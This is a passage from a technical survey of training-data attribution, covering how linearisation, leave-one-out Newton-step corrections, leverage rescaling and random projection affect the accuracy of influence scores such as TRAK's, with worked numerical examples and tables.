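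Softmax regression can avoid this error because its exact Hessian has a simple formula. In the block for classes $a$ and $b$, an example $j$ with input $x_j$ contributes $x_jx_j^{\top}$ times $p_a(1-p_a)$ if $a = b$, and times $-p_ap_b$ otherwise. The relative error of an influence estimate that uses this matrix shrinks as $n$ grows. Linearising the separate class scores gives the same matrix, because they are already linear. In a deep network, however, that requires one gradient per class for every example, while linearising the log-odds requires only one per example. With two classes the problem disappears, because the log-odds are then the difference between two linear scores. Tong and colleagues therefore treat the linearisation error as exactly zero in their tests on two-class logistic regression.

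### Bounds for related and unrelated queries

Tong and colleagues prove bounds on the linearisation error for their two extreme queries, the removed example itself and an input independent of the training data. The table gives the bounds' orders of magnitude, without slowly growing factors. The bounds hold for all training examples at once, with probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows, if $\|\theta^*\|^2$ grows more slowly than $n$.

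| Query | True effect | Linearisation error | Linearised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removed example | $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2/n$ | at most $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2/n$ | at least $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2/n$ |
| Independent | at most $\lVert\theta^*\rVert/n$ | at most $\lVert\theta^*\rVert/n$ | at most $\lVert\theta^*\rVert/n$ |

In both rows the error can be as large as the effect, because the $C$ part of the Hessian can be as large as the $G$ part. Tong and colleagues assume that the curvature of each output is at most of order $1/\|\theta^*\|^2$. Adding up $n$ curvatures of that size can give a $C$ of order $n/\|\theta^*\|^2$, the same order as $G$.

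An error as large as the effect could cancel it, so the error bound alone does not guarantee that linearisation preserves the gap between related and unrelated examples. That guarantee comes from the lower bound in the first row, which needs a separate proof. The linearised effect is roughly $\ell_i'\,\nabla f_q^{\top}G^{-1}\nabla f_i$, and linearisation changes only the matrix in the middle. When the query is the removed example, the same gradient appears on both sides of the matrix, so the product is a kind of squared length and is at least $\|\nabla f_i\|^2$ divided by the largest eigenvalue of $G$. Since $G$ and $H$ have eigenvalues of the same order, exchanging them changes this effect by at most a constant factor.

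For an independent query, the refit moves the parameters in a direction unrelated to the query in both the linearised and the real model, so the linearised effect stays as small as the true one. Linearisation distorts each case by a constant, so the gap of $\|\theta^*\|$ between the cases remains if $\|\theta^*\|$ is large compared with those constants. In a network whose curvature varies a thousandfold between directions, the constants could easily be larger than the gap.

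The theorems give upper bounds on the error, but their proofs do not show that the error gets that large. Tong and colleagues bound the true effect and the linearised effect separately and add the two bounds, which would give the same order even if the effects were nearly equal. Their evidence that the bound is tight comes from simulations of three-class softmax regression, in which the error grew at the same rate as the effect.

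The choice of output probably matters here. Suppose the output depends only on the input, as in ordinary regression, and the labels come from the model itself, as the theory assumes. Then the loss slopes at the true parameters average to zero for every input, so the terms of $C$ largely cancel, and $C$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$ while $G$ grows like $n$. The relative error should then fade once $n$ is much larger than $d$, and the bound would be loose. The log-odds of the correct class also depend on the label, and their loss slopes are all negative, so they don't cancel. The slopes in the one-parameter example don't cancel either, because the targets are systematically wrong for the model.

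### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

The main theoretical reason to expect that a network's outputs curve little is width, the number of units in each layer. Consider a network with one input and $h$ hidden units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{h}}\sum_{r=1}^{h} a_r\,\sigma(w_r x)$$

where each $a_r$ is fixed at $1$ or $-1$, $\sigma$ is a smooth function and training adjusts the weights $w_r$. The gradient has $h$ entries, each of order $1/\sqrt{h}$, so its length is of order 1 at any width. The matrix of second derivatives is diagonal because each weight affects only its own unit. Its entries are also of order $1/\sqrt{h}$, and the largest entry of a diagonal matrix sets its size. An example's contribution to $C$ therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{h}$, while its contribution to $G$ does not. Going from 100 units to 10,000 makes the missing part ten times smaller in comparison.

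A wide network can change its output noticeably while each weight moves only slightly, because many small movements add up. The dot product of two examples' gradients, $\nabla f_i^{\top}\nabla f_j$, then stays nearly constant during training. The table of these dot products is the neural tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that this kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width, so the network trains exactly like its tangent at the initial weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in 2019 that finite networks can also behave this way, which is usually called "lazy training".

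The formal results cover a narrow case. As *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes, the proof that the tangent remains accurate throughout training applies to the squared loss in infinitely wide networks with random initial weights. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the theory to transformers, the architecture of language models, that start from pretrained weights, but still needs very large widths. A network wide enough to be nearly linear usually has more parameters than examples, so the wide-network argument applies where the main theorems of Tong and colleagues do not. For a network with one hidden layer, their conditions require $n$ to be much larger than $h^2$.

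TRAK requires a weaker assumption than lazy training because it takes the tangent at the end of training, when the gradients already reflect what the network has learned. The kernel may change a lot early in training without harming this tangent. In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026), the kernel of a vision transformer on ten training points changed sharply during the first 50 epochs (passes through the data) and then stayed almost constant until epoch 800. This is encouraging but limited evidence for using the late tangent, because a kernel also stops changing when the weights stop moving, even in a strongly curved network. In addition, a network retrained from scratch without one example goes through the early phase again, when a small difference could lead to a different kernel.

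### How linear fine-tuned networks are

The tangent is more promising for fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained network on a new task, than for training from scratch. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) summarises the common view that the tangent often fails for ordinary networks of finite width but stays accurate during fine-tuning, because the pretrained weights move so little. TRAK's benchmarks fit this view, since its highest LDS was on BERT-base, the only fine-tuned network of the four, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

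The weights of large models move very little during fine-tuning. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports that fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions changed the weights by less than 0.8 per cent overall. Small movements can still change the kernel, so the paper also measures the cosine between the kernel's tables of dot products before and after fine-tuning. This cosine is 1 if the two tables are proportional. It was between 0.95 and 0.99 for the yes-or-no questions and between 0.92 and 0.97 for school science questions. For the science questions, almost all of the change happened in the first of four epochs.

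These cosines probably overstate how well the tangent would work for attribution. The kernel in the paper is approximated from the network's internal activations, which is exact only if training changes just the final layer. A cosine also mostly reflects the kernel's few largest directions. In the same paper, the kernel of RoBERTa-base, a smaller language model, had an effective rank (its total size divided by its largest eigenvalue) of at most 4, even with 2,000 examples. But influence estimates invert the curvature matrix, which amplifies the small directions, and these could change completely with little effect on the cosine.

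The kind of fine-tuning also affects how much the kernel changes. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compared the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 256 inputs before and after training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, left the kernel almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, changed it more, and less evenly. Attribution usually concerns supervised examples, which are the less favourable case for linearisation.

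Other tests measure how well a first-order expansion predicts a fine-tuned network's outputs or losses. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, found average relative errors of 1.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, 2.4 per cent on modular arithmetic and 0.5 per cent for language models that learn from examples in their prompt. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports errors below 5 per cent for four language models with 1.7 to 34 billion parameters, with generally smaller errors for the larger models. These models were trained with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The matrices usually ended within 10 per cent of their starting point.

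Such results show that the tangent can predict the outcome of a short fine-tuning run. They are weak evidence that it can predict the effect of removing one example, which is usually far smaller than 1 per cent of the loss. In the one-parameter example, the tangent was accurate to a few millionths but still gave an effect 40 per cent too large.

Local expansions also become less accurate with larger steps. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used a quadratic expansion to predict how much fine-tuning on computer code would raise a model's loss on its original data. The prediction was close at low learning rates (the size of each training step) but increasingly too high at larger ones. A quadratic expansion of the loss includes $C$, the curvature that the tangent leaves out, so this error came from the distance moved.

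Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA and compared its predictions with those of a linearised model. To keep the network close to its tangent, they penalised the squared distance from the pretrained weights. The table shows their results on SST-2, the task of judging whether a film review is positive. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when two models predict the same probabilities.

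| Strength of the penalty | Distance moved | Divergence from linearised model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
| None | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |

The penalty brings the two models closer, but they remain well apart. If the divergence is an average per review, 0.5 is roughly the difference between a prediction of 95 per cent and one of 50 per cent. Even the strongest penalty left a divergence of 0.32, and it lowered accuracy by about two points. On CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the divergence was smaller, at 0.21 without the penalty and 0.11 with the strongest one. That penalty lowered accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning is not always linear. They cite Malladi and colleagues (2023), who found that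 language models behaved like their tangent in some tasks but not in others, and that a meaningful prompt was important for this behaviour.

For attribution, measuring $C$ would be a more relevant test. Multiplying a vector by the full Hessian and by the Gauss-Newton matrix takes little computation, and subtracting the second product from the first gives $C$ times the vector. If the vector is a linearised parameter change $G^{-1}g_i$, comparing this difference with $g_i$ would show, without retraining the network, how much of the removed example's gradient the tangent model fails to account for.

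## The leave-one-out formula and when it breaks

Linearisation turns the network into a regression with a convex loss, but computing exact scores would still require refitting the regression once for each of the $n$ training examples. Approximate leave-one-out (ALO) replaces each refit with one Newton step, and all $n$ steps can be computed from a single matrix inverse. The result differs from the plain influence function by one factor per example, which is close to 1 when $n$ is far larger than $d$ and can be very large otherwise.

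### From a Newton step to a division

Newton's method fits a quadratic to the loss at the current point and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. To remove example $i$, the method starts at $\hat\theta$ and minimises the loss of the other $n-1$ examples. The gradients of all $n$ examples add up to zero at $\hat\theta$, so the gradient of the remaining ones is $-g_i$. The step is therefore

$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta \approx H_{-i}^{-1} g_i$$

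where $H_{-i}$ is the Hessian without example $i$. The influence function has the same gradient but the Hessian of all $n$ examples. Inverting a new matrix for every example would take on the order of $nd^3$ operations, or 50 trillion for 50,000 examples and 1,000 parameters.

In a regression, the loss of an example depends on the parameters only through its output. Its contribution to the Hessian is therefore $\ell_i''\,\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\top}$, a rank-one matrix, which has curvature along a single direction. Write $G$ for the Hessian of the whole regression and $u = G^{-1}\nabla f_i$. Multiplying $u$ by the Hessian without example $i$ gives

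$$\left(G - \ell_i''\,\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\top}\right)u = (1-h_i)\,\nabla f_i, \qquad h_i = \ell_i''\,\nabla f_i^{\top}G^{-1}\nabla f_i$$

The number $h_i$ is the leverage of the example. Dividing both sides by $1-h_i$ shows that the reduced matrix turns $u/(1-h_i)$ into $\nabla f_i$, and since $g_i = \ell_i'\,\nabla f_i$, the Newton step is

$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{G^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i}$$

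This is a case of the Sherman–Morrison identity, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change. The Newton step points in the same direction as the influence estimate and is $1/(1-h_i)$ times as long. Multiplying the Newton step by the query's gradient gives the ALO score.

Statisticians have used such formulas for decades. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, built measures of each observation's effect from quantities that the fitting program has already computed, and called them "essentially 'free for the asking.'" As Rodríguez explains in his course notes, Pregibon showed that the standard deletion formula for linear models also works for logistic regression, as a one-step approximation. Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error*, extended the approach to many kinds of penalised regression. They wanted to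 estimate how well a model predicts new data, so they needed the effect of each example on its own prediction, which is

$$f_i(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f_i(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\ell_i'}{\ell_i''}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}$$

The formula is exact for least squares, because the loss is quadratic and one Newton step reaches its minimum. In this case $\ell_i''$ is 1 and $\ell_i'$ is the output minus the target. If an example has leverage 0.5 and the full model's output misses its target by 3, the model trained without that example misses it by 6.

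### Average leverage and the missing half

The leverages of all $n$ examples add up to $d$, the number of parameters. Each $h_i$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $G^{-1}\,\ell_i''\,\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\top}$. The matrices $\ell_i''\,\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\top}$ sum to $G$, so the leverages sum to the trace of $G^{-1}G$, which is $d$. The average leverage is therefore $d/n$.

In a least-squares regression with 500 parameters and 1,000 examples, the average leverage is one half. For an example with that leverage, the influence function gives half the true change, because it omits the division by $1 - 0.5$. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of data.

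| Examples ($d$ = 500) | Average leverage | Influence estimate at that leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.83 | 17% of the true change |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

If the features are independent draws from a normal distribution, the leverages stay close to their average. With 1,000 examples their standard deviation is about 0.02, so nearly every estimate is between 45 and 55 per cent of the true change. The influence function therefore ranks the examples almost correctly, even though it underestimates their effects by about half. Leverages can vary much more in real data, which makes the ranking less accurate too.

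### How accurate one Newton step is

For other losses the curvature changes as the parameters move, so a Newton step misses the new minimum. The table shows the effect of removing one negative example from the training data of a logistic regression with a single parameter, the log-odds of a positive label. Before the removal, 80 per cent of the labels are positive.

| Examples | Exact change | Influence estimate | ALO |
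|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.556 |
| 100 | 0.0513 | 0.0500 | 0.0505 |
| 1,000 | 0.005013 | 0.005000 | 0.005005 |

ALO is more accurate in every row, but not by much, because with one parameter the leverage is only $1/n$. The remaining 20 per cent error in the first row comes from the change in curvature, which dividing by $1-h_i$ does not correct.

Tong and colleagues bound this error for the linearised model. When the query is the removed example, the error is at most of order $\|\theta^*\|^2/n^{3/2}$, against an effect of order $\|\theta^*\|^2/n$. For an independent query, the error is at most of order $\|\theta^*\|/n^{3/2}$, against an effect of up to $\|\theta^*\|/n$. In both cases the error is smaller than the effect by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, or 100 for 10,000 examples, ignoring slowly growing factors. They conclude that this step of TRAK is harmless, and ALO nearly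 matches exact refitting in their simulations.

The bound for independent queries does not guarantee a small relative error, because the effect itself is only bounded above. Some independent queries have effects far below that upper bound, and their relative error could be large. The theorems also require $\|\theta^*\|^2/n$ to vanish as $n$ grows. Under the assumed curvature, every leverage is of this order and so tends to zero. The theorems therefore do not cover a growing model whose average leverage stays at one half, where the division matters most.

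Rubinstein and Hopkins compare the Newton step with the influence function. They study logistic regression with independent, normally distributed features and a best parameter vector of fixed length. They remove $s$ examples at once, so the Newton step uses the Hessian of the remaining examples. The table gives the order of magnitude of the length of the parameter error, ignoring logarithmic factors.

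| Removed set | Size of the Newton step | Newton-step error | Gap between Newton step and influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $\sqrt{sd}/n$ | $sd/n^2$ | $(s^{3/2}d^{1/2} + s^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |
| Worst case | at most $(\sqrt{sd}+s)/n$ | $(s^2 + sd)/n^2$ | $(s^2 + s^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

Each gradient has length about $\sqrt d$, so $s$ gradients in random directions have a sum of length about $\sqrt{sd}$. Deliberately choosing examples whose gradients point partly in the same direction can add a component of length $s$. Dividing these lengths by the curvature, which is of order $n$, gives the step sizes in the first column.

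Removing one example has an effect of order $\sqrt d/n$. The Newton step's error is of order $d/n^2$, so its relative error is of order $\sqrt d/n$. The influence function's error is of order $d^{3/2}/n^2$, so its relative error is of order $d/n$, the same order as the average leverage. With 100 parameters and 100,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the relative error is one part in a thousand for the influence function and one in ten thousand for the Newton step.

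For random sets of any size, the same division gives $(s+d)/n$ for the gap and $\sqrt{sd}/n$ for the Newton step. The influence function loses accuracy because the examples have leverage ($d/n$) and because less data remains ($s/n$). The Newton step is clearly better when $s$ and $d$ are very different, but the two relative errors have the same order when $s$ and $d$ are similar. For worst-case sets, the Newton step has a proven advantage only when $d$ is much larger than $s$, because otherwise the $s^2$ terms dominate both columns.

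Rubinstein and Hopkins prove matching upper and lower bounds, so these rates are tight. The proofs require $n$ to be much larger than $d^2$ and $s^2$, which excludes the regression with 500 parameters and 1,000 examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random sets hold until $d$ or $s$ is a fixed fraction of $n$. For worst-case sets, they expect an additional Newton-step error of $s^2d^{3/2}/n^3$, because removals can move the parameters in the direction of a single remaining example whose curvature changes unusually fast.

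### Convexity near the Newton step

Earlier proofs assumed global strong convexity, meaning that the loss on the remaining examples curves by at least some fixed positive amount at every parameter vector. Logistic regression violates this assumption because its curvature, $p(1-p)$, shrinks exponentially as the parameters grow.

A penalty on large parameters restores the condition, but the resulting guarantees are weak. Koh and colleagues prove a bound on the Newton-step error that is proportional to $1/(\sigma+\lambda)^3$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. In practice $\lambda$ is small. Rubinstein and Hopkins find that, with the $\lambda$ that predicts best on new data, bounds of this kind grow with the amount of data even though the true error falls. Some earlier work required curvature only between the old and the retrained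 parameters, but checking that requires knowing the retrained parameters.

The proof by Rubinstein and Hopkins replaces these requirements with conditions near the end of the Newton step, a point one can compute. If the Hessian were constant along the step, the gradient at its end would be zero. The Hessian changes a little, so a small gradient of length at most $C_h$ remains. Suppose the loss has curvature of at least $c$ everywhere within a distance $r$ of the end point. Moving outwards by a distance $t$ raises the slope by at least $ct$, so the loss is rising beyond $t = C_h/c$. If $C_h/c$ is less than $r$, a minimum lies within $C_h/c$ of the end point. For a convex loss, a local minimum is also the global one, so retraining ends there.

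The third derivative of the total loss, which measures how fast the Hessian changes, is of order $n$. Multiplying it by the squared step length, $sd/n^2$, gives a $C_h$ of order $sd/n$. Dividing that by the curvature, which is also of order $n$, gives the rate for random sets, $sd/n^2$.

For a deep network, the theorem guarantees only that some local minimum lies close to the Newton step. Retraining may find a different one.

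### Examples with high leverage

Suppose we fit a line through the origin, $y = bx$, to five points by least squares: $(1,5)$, $(1,-1)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(10,0)$. The slope is $4/104$, or about 0.04. A point's leverage is $x^2/104$, so the last point has a leverage of about 0.96 and each of the others has about 0.01.

| Point removed | Influence estimate | ALO and exact change |
|---|---|---|
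| $(1,5)$ | −0.0477 | −0.0482 |
| $(10,0)$ | 0.0370 | 0.9615 |

The influence function ranks $(1,5)$ first, although removing $(10,0)$ changes the slope 20 times as much. The distant point pulls the fitted line so close to itself that its own error is small, so its gradient underestimates the effect of removing it. Because the loss is quadratic, ALO corrects this exactly.

In logistic regression the correction is only approximate. Breheny's lecture notes on regression call one-step approximations "usually pretty good" but add that they may be quite different from the true value for a point with very large influence. Leverage does not always reveal such a point. Suppose a one-parameter logistic regression has nine positive examples and one negative. Removing the negative example leaves only positive labels, so the best log-odds become infinite. ALO predicts an increase of 1.11, although the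 example's leverage is just 0.1. The local conditions correctly fail here because the remaining loss keeps falling as the parameter grows, so no neighbourhood of the Newton step contains a minimum.

### Large and coherent groups

For a group, the leverages become a table. Let $L$ have one row and one column for each of the $s$ removed examples, with entries

$$L_{ij} = \sqrt{\ell_i''\,\ell_j''}\;\nabla f_i^{\top}G^{-1}\nabla f_j$$

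The diagonal holds the individual leverages, and the other entries measure how much pairs of examples overlap. The same algebra as before, applied to $s$ examples, gives the Newton step's prediction for a query:

$$a^{\top}(I-L)^{-1}r, \qquad a_i = \sqrt{\ell_i''}\;\nabla f_q^{\top}G^{-1}\nabla f_i, \qquad r_i = \frac{\ell_i'}{\sqrt{\ell_i''}}$$

The influence function replaces the inverse with the identity and predicts $a^{\top}r$. Adding up the ALO scores of the individual examples keeps the diagonal of $L$ but drops the off-diagonal entries, which represent the overlaps between examples.

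The overlaps can make the Newton step much larger than the influence estimate, for example when a group contains identical copies. If there are $s$ copies of one example with leverage $h$, every entry of $L$ equals $h$ and the Newton step is $1/(1-sh)$ times the influence estimate. Koh and colleagues derive this formula for binary linear classifiers. With $h = 0.01$ and 50 copies, the factor is 2. The sum of the individual ALO scores is only 1.01 times the influence estimate, because removing one copy has little effect while the other 49 remain.

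Overlap can even reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose two examples in a least-squares model each have a leverage of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4, with $a = (1, 0)$ and $r = (-1, 1.5)$. Removing only the first changes the query's prediction by −2, and removing only the second leaves it unchanged. Removing both changes it by +1.1, because the second example affects the prediction once the first is gone. The influence estimate for the pair (−1) and the sum of the ALO scores (−2) both have the wrong sign. Koh and colleagues built sets of synthetic examples with the same kind of sign reversal.

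Such reversals seem to be rare in practice. Koh and colleagues computed the Newton step for their coherent groups on some datasets, and it was close to the result of retraining, with somewhat larger errors for the hospital records. Most of the influence function's shortfall therefore came from using the outdated Hessian. They also tested natural groups, such as all the sentence pairs one crowdworker wrote for a language task. Rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. They could not explain why the correlations were so high, since their theory allowed much lower ones.

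### Rescaled influence functions

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) offers an explanation for why plain influence estimates can rank groups of examples correctly but still be too small. It uses an individual Newton step for each example, which in logistic regression means dividing the influence estimate by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage. The estimate for a group is the sum over its members. If all the leverages are similar, each rescaled estimate is nearly the same multiple of the plain one, so the plain estimates rank groups correctly. They are too small because the multiple is always greater than 1.

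The explanation fits datasets in which $d$ is close to $n$, such as the spam emails that Koh and colleagues used, with 3,289 features and 4,137 examples. It cannot fully explain the shortfall for large groups in their hospital records. With 127 features and 20,000 patients, the average leverage is below 0.01, so dividing by $1-h_i$ changes a typical score by less than 1 per cent. That shortfall must come mainly from the overlaps between examples.

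Rescaling adds little computation and keeps the estimates additive, so one can still search for the most influential group of a given size by picking the examples with the highest scores. The Newton step needs a new calculation for each group. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaling with logistic regression on features from images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the examples. Rescaled estimates were much closer to retraining than plain ones on every dataset and agreed well with the Newton step. On a dataset of cats and dogs, the plain influence function ranked the groups incorrectly because it underestimated their effects by different amounts depending on how the groups were chosen. The rescaled estimates remained accurate there, though they had visible errors for the sound recordings and for film reviews when few examples were left.

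They also added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set and estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for that image. The plain influence function underestimated the change, and rescaling corrected most of the error. An audit based on plain influence scores could therefore miss a planted example.

The theory requires small overlaps. In least squares with normally distributed features, leverages are of order $d/n$ but overlaps are only of order $\sqrt d/n$, because gradients of different examples are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that the sum stays close to the Newton step as long as $s$ is much smaller than $n/\sqrt d$, which is about 45 for 500 parameters and 1,000 examples. Duplicates and near-duplicates, which are common in web text, violate the assumption that overlaps are small.

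Estimates for large random groups need a further correction. For the mean of 1,000 numbers, every leverage is 0.001, so both the plain and the rescaled estimates for removing 500 numbers are about half the true change. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) also multiply the sum by $n/(n-s)$, which is 2 here, and this brings the estimate within about 0.1 per cent of the true change. They prove that this doubly rescaled version comes close to the Newton step for both random and worst-case groups in their logistic model. It was also much more accurate than single rescaling when they removed random film reviews from a real dataset. The LDS does not reflect this improvement because it ignores scale.

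### More parameters than examples

When $d$ exceeds $n$, the curvature matrix $G$ has no inverse. A least-squares model with independent gradients then fits every example perfectly. Its leverages, defined through a generalised inverse, are all 1, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

A ridge penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, solves this by adding $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. ALO is still exact for least squares with this penalty, since the penalised loss is also quadratic. The leverages add up to less than $n$. If the data give $G$ the same curvature $c$ in each of $n$ directions and none in the others, the average leverage is $c/(c+\lambda)$.

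| Penalty | Average leverage | Influence estimate at that leverage |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = c/9$ | 0.9 | 10% of the true change |
| $\lambda = c$ | 0.5 | 50% |
| $\lambda = 9c$ | 0.1 | 90% |

The plain influence function therefore works in this setting only if the penalty is strong. Rubinstein and Hopkins observed this on images of dogs and fish with 2,048 features and 1,800 examples. As they weakened the penalty, the plain estimates got worse, while the rescaled ones stayed accurate.

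Rahnama Rad and Maleki prove that ALO's estimate of prediction error converges to the exact leave-one-out value as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, even when $d$ is larger than $n$. They assume normally distributed features and a smooth penalty. This supports ALO with many parameters more strongly than the theorems of Tong and colleagues do, but it concerns an average over all $n$ examples. Errors in individual effects can cancel in that average, so the result is not enough for data attribution. The calculation also remains practical with many parameters, since with a ridge penalty one can invert an $n \times n$ matrix instead of a $d \times d$ one.

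### Penalties with a corner

The lasso is a regression with the penalty $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$, which sets many parameters to exactly zero. The absolute value has a corner at zero, so it has no second derivative there and a Newton step is undefined. Rahnama Rad and Maleki replace the corner with a smooth curve, apply ALO, and take the limit as the curve approaches the original corner. This gives the usual formula, restricted to the nonzero parameters. The penalty adds no curvature for these, because the absolute value is straight on either side of zero.

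The formula keeps zero parameters fixed at zero and lets nonzero ones move in a straight line. It fails when removing an example changes which parameters are zero. In the earlier example, the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, adding a penalty of $30|\theta|$ moves the minimum from 8 to $(40-30)/5 = 2$. Removing the 4 changes it to $(36-30)/4 = 1.5$, and ALO correctly predicts the change of $-0.5$. Removing the 20 leaves a sum of 20, which is less than 30, so the penalty holds the parameter at zero and the true change is $-2$. ALO predicts $-4.5$, which would take the parameter past the penalty's corner at zero to $-2.5$.

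The derivation also assumes that no zero parameter is on the verge of becoming nonzero. When some parameters are, Rahnama Rad and Maleki bound the leverage by computing it once without these borderline parameters and once with them. A large difference between the two values suggests that the formula is unreliable for that example.

### When TRAK can drop the denominator

TRAK computes its leverages from projected gradients without a penalty. The trace argument applies again, with $k$ features in place of $d$:

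$$\sum_i \ell_i''\,\phi_i^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i = \operatorname{tr}(I_k) = k$$

The average leverage is therefore $k/n$, regardless of the size of the original network. With 4,000 features and 50,000 examples, the average is 0.08, and omitting the denominator lowers a typical score by only about 8 per cent. With 5,000 examples, as in a small fine-tuning set, the average is 0.8, and omitting the denominator reduces a typical score to a fifth of its correct size.

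A uniform error of this kind would not affect the ranking. CIFAR-2 has 10,000 training images, so 2,000 features would give an average leverage of 0.2 on the full set. Including the denominator in the CIFAR-2 tests still did not change the LDS, which similar leverages across the images would explain. But leverages can differ between examples. If one example has a leverage of 0.5 and another 0.95, omitting the denominator shrinks the first score by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 20. Dropping the denominator is therefore safe for both the size and the ranking of the scores only if $k$ is far below $n$ and no individual leverage is close to 1. Computing the leverages takes little extra work, since TRAK already has the projected gradients and the matrix inverse.

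## What random projection does to the scores

Projecting the gradients from $d$ dimensions to $k$ makes TRAK's scores too small, and it shrinks the scores of influential examples more than those of unrelated ones. If $k$ is small enough, the scores of influential examples can't be distinguished from noise.

### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees

The usual justification for random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Take $n$ fixed points in $d$ dimensions and an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $k$ is at least of order $\log n/\varepsilon^2$, there is a matrix $A$ with $k$ rows that nearly preserves the distance between every pair of points $u$ and $v$:

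$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|u-v\|^2 \;\le\; \|Au-Av\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,\|u-v\|^2$$

A random matrix with normally distributed entries, scaled by $1/\sqrt k$, has this property with high probability. Each entry of a shortened vector comes from one random direction, and its square before scaling is a noisy estimate of the original squared length. Averaging $k$ such estimates leaves a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/k}$. The required $k$ does not depend on the original dimension $d$. Under a common version of the lemma, which has a constant of 8, 50,000 points with a tolerance of 10 per cent need about 8,700 dimensions, whether the original vectors have a million entries or a billion.

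The lemma also covers dot products, because $u^{\top}v = \tfrac14\left(\|u+v\|^2 - \|u-v\|^2\right)$. However, the error in a dot product is proportional to the lengths of the two vectors, not to the dot product. Two unrelated gradients of length 1 with 10,000 entries typically have a dot product of about 0.01. Projecting them down to 100 entries adds a random error of about 0.1, ten times the original dot product.

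### Inverting a projected matrix

A more serious problem is that the score contains an inverse. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that preserving distances between gradients does not control the effect of projecting the curvature matrix and then inverting it.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the curvature is 1 in both directions, and an example has the gradient $(1, 0)$. Without projection, the example's score on itself is 1, leaving out the loss slope and the denominator. Projecting to one dimension with the random vector $(3, 4)$ changes the gradient to 3 and the curvature to $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$, so the score falls to $3^2/25 = 0.36$. Doubling the random vector would not change the score, because it would multiply both the squared gradient and the curvature by 4. The projected score can never exceed 1, and its average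 over all random directions is $k/d = 1/2$, where $k = 1$ is the projected dimension and $d = 2$ is the number of parameters.

In general, projection replaces $G^{-1}$ in the score by $P(P^{\top}GP)^{-1}P^{\top}$. If the curvature has the same value $c$ in every direction, then $G = cI$ and

$$P(P^{\top}GP)^{-1}P^{\top} = \frac1c\,P(P^{\top}P)^{-1}P^{\top} = \frac1c\,\Pi$$

The matrix $\Pi$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of $P$ and discards the rest. The projected score is therefore the dot product of the remaining parts of the two gradients, divided by $c$.

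When an example is its own query, that dot product is the squared length of the part that remains after projection. A random subspace is equally likely to point in any direction, so projecting onto it keeps, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of any vector's squared length, and the score shrinks by the same factor.

After projection, two unrelated gradients of length 1 each have length about $\sqrt{k/d}$. Random vectors in $k$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt k$, so the dot product is about $(k/d)/\sqrt k = \sqrt k/d$, compared with about $1/\sqrt d$ before projection. Scores between unrelated examples therefore shrink only to about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of their original size.

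Projection lowers the average leverage from $d/n$ to $k/n$ even when the curvature varies, which confirms the first factor. The leverage of an individual example can fall by more or less than this.

### An example with 10,000 parameters

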